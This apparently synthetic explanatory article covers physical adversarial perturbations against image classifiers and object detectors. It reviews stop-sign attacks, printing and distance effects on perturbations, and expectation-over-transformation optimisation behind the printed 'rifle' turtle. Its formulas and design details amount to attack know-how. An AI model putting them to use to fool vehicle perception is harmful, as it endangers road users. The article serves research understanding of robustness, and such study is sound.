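# Adversarial perturbations that hold across viewing conditions, and what they reveal about visual representations

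## The question and the basic ideas

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or object that makes a neural network give a wrong answer, although a person still sees the original thing. An attacker finds it by optimisation, using a computer to search for the pattern that pushes the network furthest from the right answer. The attacker controls every pixel the network receives from a digital image, but has far less control with a physical object, because the pixels also depend on the viewing conditions. A camera may capture a road sign from 50 metres or 5, from the front or the side, at noon or dusk. A perturbation is view-robust if it stays adversarial over a stated range of these conditions.

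Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), asked whether anyone can construct examples that are adversarial for "many or most viewing conditions". Such a construction, they argued, should offer very significant insights into how deep networks represent patterns internally. If it isn't possible, there is a good prospect that adversarial examples will become a curiosity with little practical impact. Their own tests suggested it might not be possible, since the stop signs they altered with the methods then available fooled a network only from certain distances.

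A pattern that works from most viewing positions may still reveal little about the network if, for example, it works by hiding most of the object. A pattern can also do harm even if it works only from a narrow band of positions, because a car might pass through that band just when it has to brake.

### How a small change fools a network

A classifier takes a whole image and gives it one label. A detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. Detection is harder because a distant sign may cover only a small part of the frame. A detector can also fail in more ways, since it may put the wrong label on a box or draw no box at all.

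Both kinds of network learn by reducing a cost, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to bring the cost down. An attacker does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image to drive the cost up. The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

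$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

Here *X* is the original image, a list of numbers with one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and *y*<sub>true</sub> is its correct label. *J* is the loss, which for a classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient ∇<sub>X</sub>*J* is a list as long as the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the matching number in the image increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every number in the image moves up or down by ε, whichever way raises the loss. The step size ε is also the perturbation budget, the largest change that the optimiser is allowed to make. The method is fast because computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network.

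Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small step can be enough. Suppose that the model multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average size of *m*. A perturbation that follows the sign of each weight shifts the sum by ε*mn*. Each input changes by at most ε, but the shift in the sum grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01 (invented for illustration) and an ε of 0.007, each input adds 0.00007 on average, and together they add about 10.5. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. The calculation is exact for a linear model and approximate for a deep network, but it was accurate enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to change how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled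 a photograph of a panda. They used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Computing the gradient in the formula requires access to the network. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the architecture and the weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, subdivide black-box attacks by whether the output includes confidence scores or only a label. They also describe transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the pattern on one model and tries it on another. This often works because networks with different architectures and training data tend to make mistakes on the same adversarial images.

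An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The formula changes only slightly for a targeted attack. The attacker replaces the true label with the desired false one and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the false label. Untargeted success is the weaker result, since the model may only have mistaken one breed of sled dog for another. Recent work tends to distinguish the two. *VIPA* (2026), which studies patterns of light projected onto an object, reports a success rate for each, along with measures of how visible the pattern is.

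Perturbations also differ in how visible they are. Faint ones change every pixel in the image slightly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at or below 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. Lu and colleagues allowed 51, a fifth of the scale, so that nobody could blame the failure of their attacks on perturbations that were too small. An adversarial patch is a localised pattern on or near the object, and it need not be faint. In the default setting of *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the patch covers 20% of the target.

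Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. For example, one that withstands only rotation of up to 30 degrees can be smaller than one that withstands rotation, shifting and rescaling together. A faint pattern that works from every view would therefore be more remarkable than a large patch that does the same.

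### Printed images, photographed head-on

By 2017 there was evidence that adversarial images could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial versions of photographs for Inception v3, which sorts images into a thousand categories, using the fast method and two variants that repeat it in small steps. They printed the clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out the pictures and gave them to the classifier. Each experiment used 102 images.

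With the fast method at an ε of 16, the classifier correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographed clean images but only 36.4% of the photographed adversarial ones. The destruction rate measures how much of an attack is lost in printing and photography. Among images that the network labels correctly when clean and wrongly after the digital attack, it is the share that the network labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. The rate was 12.5% for the fast method at an ε of 16 and 90.3% for the variant that steers towards the least likely label, at an ε of 4. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" suggests that printing and photography wipe out the finer adjustments that make the repeated methods more effective on a screen. Separate software tests supported this explanation. Changes of brightness and contrast did little damage to the perturbations, while blur, noise and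 JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of those from the repeated methods.

Kurakin and colleagues also showed some of their printed images to a phone app that ran a different model, and its labels changed from right to wrong. This was a black-box attack on a physical object, but the demonstration used too few pictures to estimate a success rate.

The experiment tested the effects of ink, lens and sensor from what amounted to a single position, so it did not settle the question of viewing conditions. The photographer held the camera "approximately straight at the page" in normal indoor light. Software then used markers in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and cut out every picture as a square of the original size, which removed most of the remaining tilt and difference in scale before classification. Lu and colleagues objected that the photographs were taken from a short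 distance, with one photograph for each image. Athalye and colleagues added that the experiment had not tested rotation, skew, shifting or zoom. Kurakin and colleagues had not claimed otherwise. They had not tried to make their perturbations survive being photographed, and they regarded their success rates as a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could reach.

### Measures of success

The destruction rate compares images before and after a transformation. For one altered object that a camera sees from many positions, Athalye and colleagues defined adversariality:

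$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[C(t(x'), y_{adv})]$$

*T* is the chosen distribution of views, *t* is one view drawn from it, and *t*(*x′*) is the picture of the altered object *x′* in that view. *C* is 1 if the network gives the attacker's label *y*<sub>adv</sub> and 0 otherwise, so adversariality is the share of sampled views in which the network gives that label.

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its aim. The aim may be a chosen label, any wrong label or a missing detection box, so two success rates are comparable only if the aims match. Networks also make mistakes about unaltered objects, particularly distant ones, so Yuan and Zhang report attack gain for untargeted and disappearance attacks. Attack gain is the success rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it in the same views.

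In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels ten pictures of stop signs. A digital perturbation aimed at the label "speed limit" makes it mislabel eight. A researcher prints those eight and photographs each once, and the classifier recognises six of them as stop signs again. The perturbation therefore fools the classifier on eight digital images but only two photographs, and the destruction rate is 6/8, or 75%.

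The researcher then photographs one of the two survivors from twenty positions, ten near and ten far. The classifier labels the sign "speed limit" in nine of the near photographs and gives another wrong label in the tenth. In the far photographs it never gives the label "speed limit", but it gives other wrong labels four times and the right one six times. Adversariality is therefore 9/20, or 45%, overall, but 90% nearby and zero far away. The untargeted success rate is 14/20, or 70%. If the classifier also mislabels a clean sign from three of the far positions, the attack gain is 55 percentage points overall but only 10 in the far group.

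### Three senses of "many or most"

A pattern may hold across viewing conditions on average, in nearly every view, or in the worst view. Adversariality measures the average, so its value depends on the range of views included. When Athalye and colleagues tested three-dimensional objects in simulation, they allowed any rotation but kept the camera distance between 2.5 and 3.0 in the simulation's units. Their method optimises one pattern over many sampled views and gives no guarantee outside the chosen range. The range must be limited in some way, because no pattern could remain adversarial under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

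To claim that a perturbation succeeds in nearly every view, a researcher has to divide the range of views into cells of distance and angle and find a high success rate in each, which takes many photographs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, a careful design by the standards of the field. Even so, 20 successes in 20 independent trials are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 86%.

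The worst-case sense changes what the attacker optimises. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, consider *K* kinds of transformation, such as rotation or a change of lighting, and write *F<sub>i</sub>*(δ) for the attacker's loss under kind *i* when the perturbation is δ. The usual approach looks for the δ that minimises the average of the *K* losses. Theirs minimises the largest:

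$$\min_{\delta} \max_{i} F_i(\delta)$$

The averaging approach can produce a perturbation that fails completely under one kind of transformation but does better under the others. The min-max approach rules out this trade-off, but each *F<sub>i</sub>* is still an average over many rotations or many lightings, so the perturbation can still fail at a single angle. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead constructs regions of inputs, some with more than 10<sup>100</sup> points, and guarantees that every point in them is adversarial. The guarantee covers mathematically defined changes in pixel intensity and geometry, so it applies to a real camera only to the extent that those definitions describe how the camera's images vary.

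Measurements on real objects show how much the choice of sense matters. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene from different positions. The attack was targeted, and the attacker had full access to the classifier. The table gives success rates by distance and viewing angle.

| Distance | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
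|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | no figure |

The patches succeeded in 45.26% of all photographs. That might count as "many" views, but not as nearly every view, since no cell's success rate exceeds 67% and the patches almost never worked in the worst cell. The best cell is at an oblique angle, where one would expect a flat patch to do badly. This is weak evidence that oblique views favour the attacker, because the mix of objects and positions may differ from cell to cell. Yuan and Zhang call the set of conditions in which a patch succeeds its operational envelope, and they argue for reporting that instead of a single rate.

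In other recent tests, attack success varied with viewing conditions in different ways. For the traffic-sign patches in *The Outline of Deception* (2025), white-box success came close to 80%, stayed comparable across angles and fell with distance. The patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) were roughly strongest head-on, as the researchers had expected, but their effect also jumped at some distances without an obvious cause. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) gives success rates averaged over a full turn of the wearer and also examines the front view separately, so readers can see differences that are lost in the average.

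Which sense matters depends on whether the system takes many pictures of an object or only one. Lu and colleagues argued that a moving car's controller could take a running majority vote over its many pictures of the same sign, so a pattern that works from only a few positions would lose the vote. By that standard, the success rate along the car's path, from where the detector can first make out the sign to where the car must brake, matters much more than an average over all directions. A patch with an overall success rate of 45% could win the vote on one road and lose it on another. Against a system that takes a single picture, one good view may be enough.

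An adversarial pattern that still fools a network after large changes of size and angle cannot depend on the exact alignment of pixels, so the network must be responding to something that persists from one view to the next. A high average success rate over a broad, stated range of views is enough reason to ask what the network is responding to, even if the pattern fails from some positions.

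## How distance, angle and light destroy an ordinary perturbation

An attacker optimises an ordinary perturbation for one fixed digital image. Once printed, the pattern reaches the network through a lens, a sensor and software, each of which alters it.

An image can be described as a sum of waves of brightness, as Levoy (2016) does in *Sampling and pixels*, a lecture on digital photography. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given width. High frequencies carry fine detail such as texture, and low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade.

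### From the printed sign to the network's input

A perturbation first loses some fine detail at the printer, which has only three or four inks and imitates other colours with a grid of dots of varying size. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) calls printing distortion the major obstacle to a physical attack. In that study, researchers printed six images with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 on a scale of 255. The classifier labelled photographs of the prints correctly when the perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method or a repeated version of it.

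Perspective then sets the size of the sign in the picture. For a sign seen head-on, the width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

where *W* is the real width, *Z* is the distance and *f* is the focal length of the camera, expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide spans 75 pixels at 10 m and 25 pixels at 30 m. Each pixel therefore covers 1 cm of the sign at 10 m and 3 cm at 30 m.

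A camera needs at least two pixels to record a light-dark cycle, because the Nyquist rate is two samples per cycle (University of Washington, *Sampling and the Nyquist rate*). The finest cycle that can survive is therefore 2 cm wide at 10 m and 6 cm wide at 30 m. Even a cycle of that width disappears if the camera moves slightly so that every pixel covers half of a light stripe and half of a dark one, because all the pixels then record the same grey.

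Cycles that are too fine for the pixel grid can leave false traces. IEEE's *Image sampling* describes how they fold back into the low frequencies and appear as coarse patterns that are not on the object, an effect called aliasing. For example, stripes with a 4 cm cycle, sampled every 3 cm, look like stripes with a 12 cm cycle. Cameras reduce the problem because each pixel measures the average light over a small square instead of the light at a point. Averaging also weakens the detail that the grid can still record. If a pixel covers a width *p* of the sign and the pattern has a cycle of width *c*, the share of the contrast that remains is

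$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi p/c)}{\pi p/c}\right|$$

The table applies this to the same sign and camera, with a perfect lens and upright stripes.

| Cycle on the sign | Contrast left at 5 m | At 10 m | At 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 90% | 64% | 21%, as a false 6 cm cycle |
| 6 cm | 99% | 95% | 64% |
| 20 cm | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% |

*The Outline of Deception* found that its traffic-sign patches worked less well at greater distances, even in high-resolution images, and gives poorer sampling as the likely reason.

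Viewing angle has a similar effect, but only across the sign's width. Turning the sign by 60 degrees halves its apparent width, so at 10 m the finest horizontal cycle that survives grows from 2 cm to 4 cm, while the finest vertical one stays at 2 cm.

University of Toronto lecture slides explain that even at its best focus, a real lens spreads each point of light into a small disc because of diffraction and imperfections in the glass. This makes the lens a low-pass filter, which weakens fine detail (high frequencies) and leaves low frequencies mostly alone. Many cameras add a second low-pass filter in front of the sensor to prevent aliasing. Software then usually shrinks the picture to the size the network accepts. If it shrinks the frame to a third of its width, the sign at 10 m has 25 pixels, as few as it had at 30 m in the full frame. Good software blurs the picture before shrinking it,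 because merely keeping every third pixel would bring the aliasing back.

Changes in light affect fine and coarse detail together, since dimming a sign also dims the perturbation on it. This may explain why the destruction rate from changes in brightness and contrast stayed below 20% for all three methods in the software tests by Kurakin and colleagues. Weather can damage coarse patterns more than fine ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured which frequencies common kinds of image damage affect, and found that fog and loss of contrast act mainly on low frequencies.

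Random sensor noise is roughly equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so noise hides fine detail first. Faint perturbations are especially vulnerable. If a perturbation raises and lowers brightness by 4 levels out of 255 in a 2 cm cycle, pixel averaging at 30 m leaves less than one level, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. The photographs taken by Kurakin and colleagues are consistent with this, as the destruction rate for the fast method rose from 12.5% at a budget of 16 to 61.1% at a budget of 2. JPEG compression, usually the last step, also tends to discard fine detail.

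A perturbation can fail even when the image loses almost no detail, so lost detail cannot be the whole explanation. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) shows a picture of a tabby cat that a perturbation made Inception v3 classify as a "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the right label. On an image 300 pixels wide, that moves each edge by about a third of a pixel. Similarly, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), by the research group labsix, shows a slight rotation changing the label from "guacamole" back to "tabby cat".

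Another result from Kurakin and colleagues supports their view that the repeated methods depend on very fine adjustments. In one set of tests, they used only images that had fooled the network with high confidence on the computer. With the basic repeated method at a budget of 16, the destruction rate was higher for these images (60.0%) than for randomly chosen ones (40.4%). With the fast method, the high-confidence images survived better than the randomly chosen ones.

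### The stop signs of July 2017

Lu and colleagues tested how these changes affect an attack on a detector. They took 180 photographs of stop signs through a car's passenger window, at various distances and angles and in varying light. They cropped the signs out of the first 100 photographs and altered them to fool YOLO, a detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for every cell at once. They altered the signs in the last 30 to fool a classifier trained on German traffic signs and the other 150 crops.

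Their three attacks were the fast sign method, a version that repeats it in 20 smaller steps, and one that uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to search for a small perturbation that produces the desired output. They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. An A4 sheet is much smaller than a stop sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road.

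YOLO was the detector for all the photographs, including those of signs altered to fool the classifier. The lower half of the table therefore measures how well an attack on one network transfers to another. Relative detection is the detection rate for altered signs divided by the rate for clean signs at the same distance. Each pair of figures gives the results at 0.5 m and 1.5 m, in that order.

| Signs | Detected | Relative detection | Destruction rate |
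|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, detector set | 65%, 28% | – | – |
| Fast sign, against detector | 57%, 29% | 88%, 104% | 78%, 82% |
| Iterative, against detector | 29%, 27% | 45%, 96% | 32%, 86% |
| L-BFGS, against detector | 34%, 33% | 52%, 118% | 51%, 93% |
| Clean, classifier set | 67%, 30% | – | – |
| Fast sign, against classifier | 47%, 7% | 70%, 23% | 70%, 22% |
| Iterative, against classifier | 40%, 20% | 60%, 67% | 60%, 67% |
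| L-BFGS, against classifier | 67%, 34% | 100%, 113% | 90%, 100% |

The iterative attack on the detector shows the effect most clearly. At 0.5 m YOLO found altered signs less than half as often as clean ones, but at 1.5 m it found both almost equally often. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance corrupts the perturbation.

Lu and colleagues also ran a road test. They printed two stop signs on large posters, each in a clean version and three altered ones, and fixed the posters one at a time to a real stop sign. Then they drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen sending two frames a second to YOLO. The detector rarely made a mistake on the altered signs. It labelled one of them a "sports ball" for two frames, which the researchers put down to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors.

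The drives are weaker evidence than the controlled test because Lu and colleagues don't give detection rates for them. At 30 km/h a car covers about 4 m between frames at that frame rate, so a narrow range of distances at which detection fails could fall between two frames. YOLO also had to be closer to detect the posters, clean or altered, than to detect a real sign.

Lu and colleagues offer even less evidence on angle. From about 20 cm away, at one camera angle, the model consistently labelled a single altered sign a "toilet" but still labelled the clean sign next to it a stop sign. They called this a simple experiment and left a thorough test of angle for later.

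### How much the experiment shows

Relative detection rose from 45% at 0.5 m to 96% at 1.5 m because YOLO found fewer of the clean signs, 28% instead of 65%. It found about the same share of the iteratively altered signs at both distances (29% and 27%), so the rise doesn't show that the perturbation weakened. At 1.5 m, a car relying on this detector would have missed nearly three quarters of the signs, whether or not anyone had altered them.

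The destruction rate avoids part of this problem. The percentages match whole-number counts among the signs that YOLO found in their clean form at the same distance. For the iterative attack on the detector, they correspond to 21 of 65 signs at 0.5 m and 24 of 28 at 1.5 m. If the signs count as independent trials, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 22 to 44% and 69 to 94%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Selection is a more likely explanation, because the 28 signs that YOLO could find at 1.5 m were presumably the clearest in the set, and the attack may have failed on most of them at 0.5 m too. Settling this would require comparing the same signs at both distances, which the totals do not allow.

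The attack on the detector was also weaker than it could have been. YOLO outputs box coordinates, object confidences and class confidences for every cell of a grid, which makes a much longer list than a classifier's class probabilities. Lu and colleagues pushed the whole list towards values near zero so that the detector would find nothing. They acknowledged that much of this effort went into changing numbers unrelated to the stop sign, and proposed attacking only the stop-sign confidence in future.

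The printed perturbations were also at a disadvantage because they were computed on tightly cropped signs but tested on signs with a background around them. Even the photographs from 0.5 m therefore showed the pattern at a scale and in surroundings for which it had not been optimised.

Fast sign perturbations made against the classifier worked better from further away. Detection of altered signs relative to clean ones fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m. At the shorter distance, YOLO found 14 of the 30 altered signs and 20 clean ones; at the longer distance, it found 2 and 9. These counts are small, but they conflict with a general rule that distance protects the detector. Lu and colleagues noticed that the perturbations made against the classifier were coarser than those made against the detector, and suggested that this made them more effective at a distance. On their account, each perturbation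 works best at a particular distance.

The experiment shows little more than that these perturbations, which nobody had optimised for other views, worked only at a particular scale. It doesn't show that every perturbation has this limit, so the title's "no need to worry" goes well beyond the evidence. Athalye replied the following week. He agreed that ordinary perturbations fail when the image is transformed, but disputed that an attacker who optimises for several scales would face the same limit.

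### The spatial frequencies of ordinary perturbations

If distance removes fine detail, its effect on an attack depends on how much of the perturbation is fine detail. Lu and colleagues only described their patterns as finer or coarser, but others have measured spatial frequencies in two ways. One is to split finished perturbations into waves and see which frequencies hold the most power. The other is to add a single wave to many images, count the errors, and repeat for each frequency.

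Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations for networks trained in the usual way were spread across all frequencies, which makes them much finer than natural photographs. Adding a single wave to images caused many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. Part of the reason is that fine detail, however faint, helps a network tell classes apart. A network trained and tested on ImageNet pictures stripped of all but their high frequencies was still right about half the time, although a person could see almost nothing in them.

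The exact profile differs between networks. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, found the greatest sensitivity at middle frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that perturbations closely follow the sensitivity of the network under attack, which varies with its architecture, data and training. This could reconcile such results. Training networks to rely on middle frequencies moved the perturbations there too.

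The pattern also holds for newer kinds of network. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a vision transformer with standard training relied more on middle frequencies than the two other models did. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested two models that handle both images and text, and found that noise did the most harm at the frequencies the models detected best.

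Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. In all eleven groups of networks they compared, perturbations had little power at the lowest spatial frequencies and more towards the high ones. The result barely changed with the attack method or budget.

Together with the earlier worked example, these measurements show how close a camera must be to record such a pattern. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side. Suppose a stop sign fills the image and the attacker prints the image 0.75 m wide. Cycles in the top octave, from 56 to 112 across the sign, are between about 0.7 and 1.3 cm wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the camera can record at most 37 cycles across the sign at 10 m and 12 at 30 m. It loses the whole top octave at 10 m and would have to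 come within about 3.4 m to record all of it.

The evidence suggests that a network isn't safe just because it ignores fine detail. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that training on blurred images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, protected a network against high-frequency perturbations. It also pointed out that this protection is useless if the attacker can use other frequencies.

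Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images, seems to shift the network's weakness to lower frequencies without removing it. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation cause the errors in standard networks, while the low and middle frequencies cause them in adversarially trained networks.

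Shao and colleagues tested the link between frequency and robustness more directly. They began with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which are harder to fool. Across their networks, robustness rose with the share of perturbation power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that matters for human recognition (rank correlation 0.98). Yet when they trained other networks to favour that band, robustness fell. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best. They concluded that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, not the main cause of the robustness.

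A coarse perturbation would survive being photographed far better than a fine one, provided that it fools the network at all. Researchers disagree about how easy such perturbations are to find. Yin and colleagues expected a search among low frequencies to find them easily, while *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* cites evidence that attacks confined to low frequencies do not easily fool standard ImageNet networks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) supports Yin and colleagues, at least for models that answer questions about images. With a budget of 8 out of 255, low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, and high-frequency attacks on 82%. These attacks were digital, so they show that coarse perturbations exist but not that they work from several distances.

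Tests of physical patches hint that coarseness helps at a distance. *AngleRoCL* (2025) tested patches made with an image generator, near and far, after removing different visual features. Patches without their fine pattern succeeded more often at the far distance (73.01%) than nearby (68.61%). Complete patches lost 4.39 percentage points from near to far but still reached 87.34%, so the fine pattern helped even where the camera recorded less of it.

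## Optimising one pattern over many views

Each of the stop-sign perturbations of July 2017 was optimised on one fixed picture. An attacker can instead search for a pattern that works on average over many pictures of the same object, each with a different simulated distance, angle or lighting. Athalye and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation (EOT). A transformation is anything that turns the attacker's pattern into the picture the network receives, and an expectation is an average weighted by probability.

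### From a distribution of views to an update

The attacker first chooses a distribution of views, *T*. For a flat picture, this could be every rotation up to 22.5 degrees either way and every scale from 0.9 to 1.4, all equally likely. The computer draws a random batch of views and works out what picture the network would receive in each. It runs the network on each picture to compute the gradient towards the attacker's label, averages the gradients, moves the pattern a small step in the average direction, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views for three-dimensional objects. Because rendering was slow, they reused up to 32 views from the previous step and drew the rest anew.

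The altered object must still look like the original, so the objective includes a penalty for visible change:

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's label *y*<sub>adv</sub> when given a picture of the altered object *x′* in view *t*. The second term compares that picture with one of the original object *x* in the same view, using LAB, which records colours as three numbers so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, which replaces a fixed perturbation budget. Because the penalty applies to the pictures and not to the object's surface, a change on the underside of an object adds no penalty in views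 from above.

For a three-dimensional object, the attacker controls the texture, the pattern of colours on the surface. Rendering turns the texture into a picture, and Athalye and colleagues model it as

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Here *x* lists the colours of the texture's points. Each row of the matrix *M* gives how much each point contributes to one pixel of the picture, and *b* adds the background. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output which texture points appear at each pixel, and recomputed *M* and *b* for every pose.

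This form makes it easy to differentiate through the rendering. If *g* is the gradient with respect to the picture's pixels, the gradient with respect to the texture is *M*<sup>T</sup>*g*. Each texture point receives gradient from every pixel it contributes to, in proportion to its contribution. Points hidden in a view receive no gradient from it. If the object is so far away that one pixel averages nine neighbouring points equally, each point receives one ninth of that pixel's gradient. A distant view can therefore shape only the coarse parts of the pattern, while a near view can also shape its details.

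The distribution can include more than camera positions. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) describes the version for adversarial patches, which averages over many background images as well as the patch's location, scale and rotation. Some defences randomly alter every incoming image, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists random operations among the things that can obstruct an attacker's gradients. An attacker using EOT can sample these operations as part of the distribution and use the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues concluded that defences based on random transformations are not secure.

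### Four pixels and two views

A small example shows what the averaging does. Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, and the network's score for the attacker's label is a weighted sum of their values, with weights (3, −1, 3, −1). The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. In the first view, the network receives the pattern unchanged. In the second, every value moves one pixel to the right, with the last value wrapping around to the first position.

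An attacker who considers only the first view should match the signs of the weights and choose ε(+1, −1, +1, −1). This raises the score by 3ε + ε + 3ε + ε = 8ε, the most that the budget allows. In the second view, the pattern is shifted by one pixel, so the network receives ε(−1, +1, −1, +1), which lowers the score by 8ε, the largest decrease the budget allows.

EOT averages the gradients from both views. The gradient is (3, −1, 3, −1) for the first and (−1, 3, −1, 3) for the second, so the average is (1, 1, 1, 1). The uniform pattern ε(+1, +1, +1, +1) therefore raises the score by 4ε in both views. To match the single-view effect of 8ε, the attacker would have to double the change to each pixel.

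The weights are the sum of two parts, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, −2, 2, −2). Shifting the pattern leaves the effect of the first part unchanged and reverses the effect of the second, so averaging over the two views keeps the first part and cancels the second. The single-view pattern gets its entire effect from the second part, which is the finest alternation that four pixels can hold. The first part is uniform brightness. Averaging over small shifts can therefore favour coarse patterns even without camera blur.

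For some sets of views, no pattern works in all of them. If the weights were (1, −1, 1, −1), any pattern that raised the score in one view would lower it by the same amount in the other, and a larger budget would not help. A view-robust pattern can exist only if the network's response to it partly persists when the view changes. In a deep network, unlike in this example, the gradient also depends on the image, and one pattern may work through different details in different views. An average gradient of zero at the start therefore does not prove that no view-robust pattern exists.

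### Flat images, rendered objects and a printed turtle

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had attacked with printed photographs. They chose the target labels at random. The 200 rendered objects in the table come from ten 3D models with 20 target labels each.

| Test | Views of each | Attacker's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
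| 1,000 flat images, simulated views | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 rendered objects, simulated views | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| One printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| One printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The network's ordinary mistakes can't explain these figures, because it gave the attacker's label to only 0.01% of the unaltered pictures in simulation and recognised the unaltered printed turtle and baseball every time. The stop-sign experiment is harder to interpret in this respect, because the detector missed many unaltered signs.

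Results varied much more for the rendered objects than for the flat images. The standard deviation of adversariality was 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4, and the method worked poorly on a minority of objects. The objects also needed larger perturbations, with an average change per pixel, measured in LAB colours, about a hundred times that for the flat images. This fits the four-pixel example, in which covering more views required a larger budget. The ratio is only a rough measure of that increase, because Athalye and colleagues used one value of λ for all the flat images but tried four for each object and target.

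The two printed objects were the first physical, three-dimensional adversarial objects. The target label was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. In another 16% of its photographs, the turtle received a different wrong label, often one related to "rifle". Colours varied from one print to the next, so Athalye and colleagues included this variation in the distribution of views, along with camera noise and changes in lighting, with brightness ranging from half to double.

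A single turtle is enough to answer Lu and colleagues' question with a "yes" over the range tested, but two objects provide little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down instead of choosing positions at random, so the 82% figure applies to those photographs, not to a precisely defined set of views.

The range tested is also very uneven. The optimisation allowed any rotation, but the camera distances, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, change an object's width in the picture by a factor of only 1.2. A stop sign's apparent width grows by that factor as a car approaches from 12 m to 10 m, but it triples between 30 m and 10 m. The flat images varied more in size, by a factor of about 1.6, but had only limited rotation within the picture. Athalye and colleagues give no breakdown of the photographs by distance. The turtle is therefore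 much better evidence about angle than about distance. It is also evidence about a classifier, whereas Lu and colleagues had tested a detector.

### Average and worst-case success

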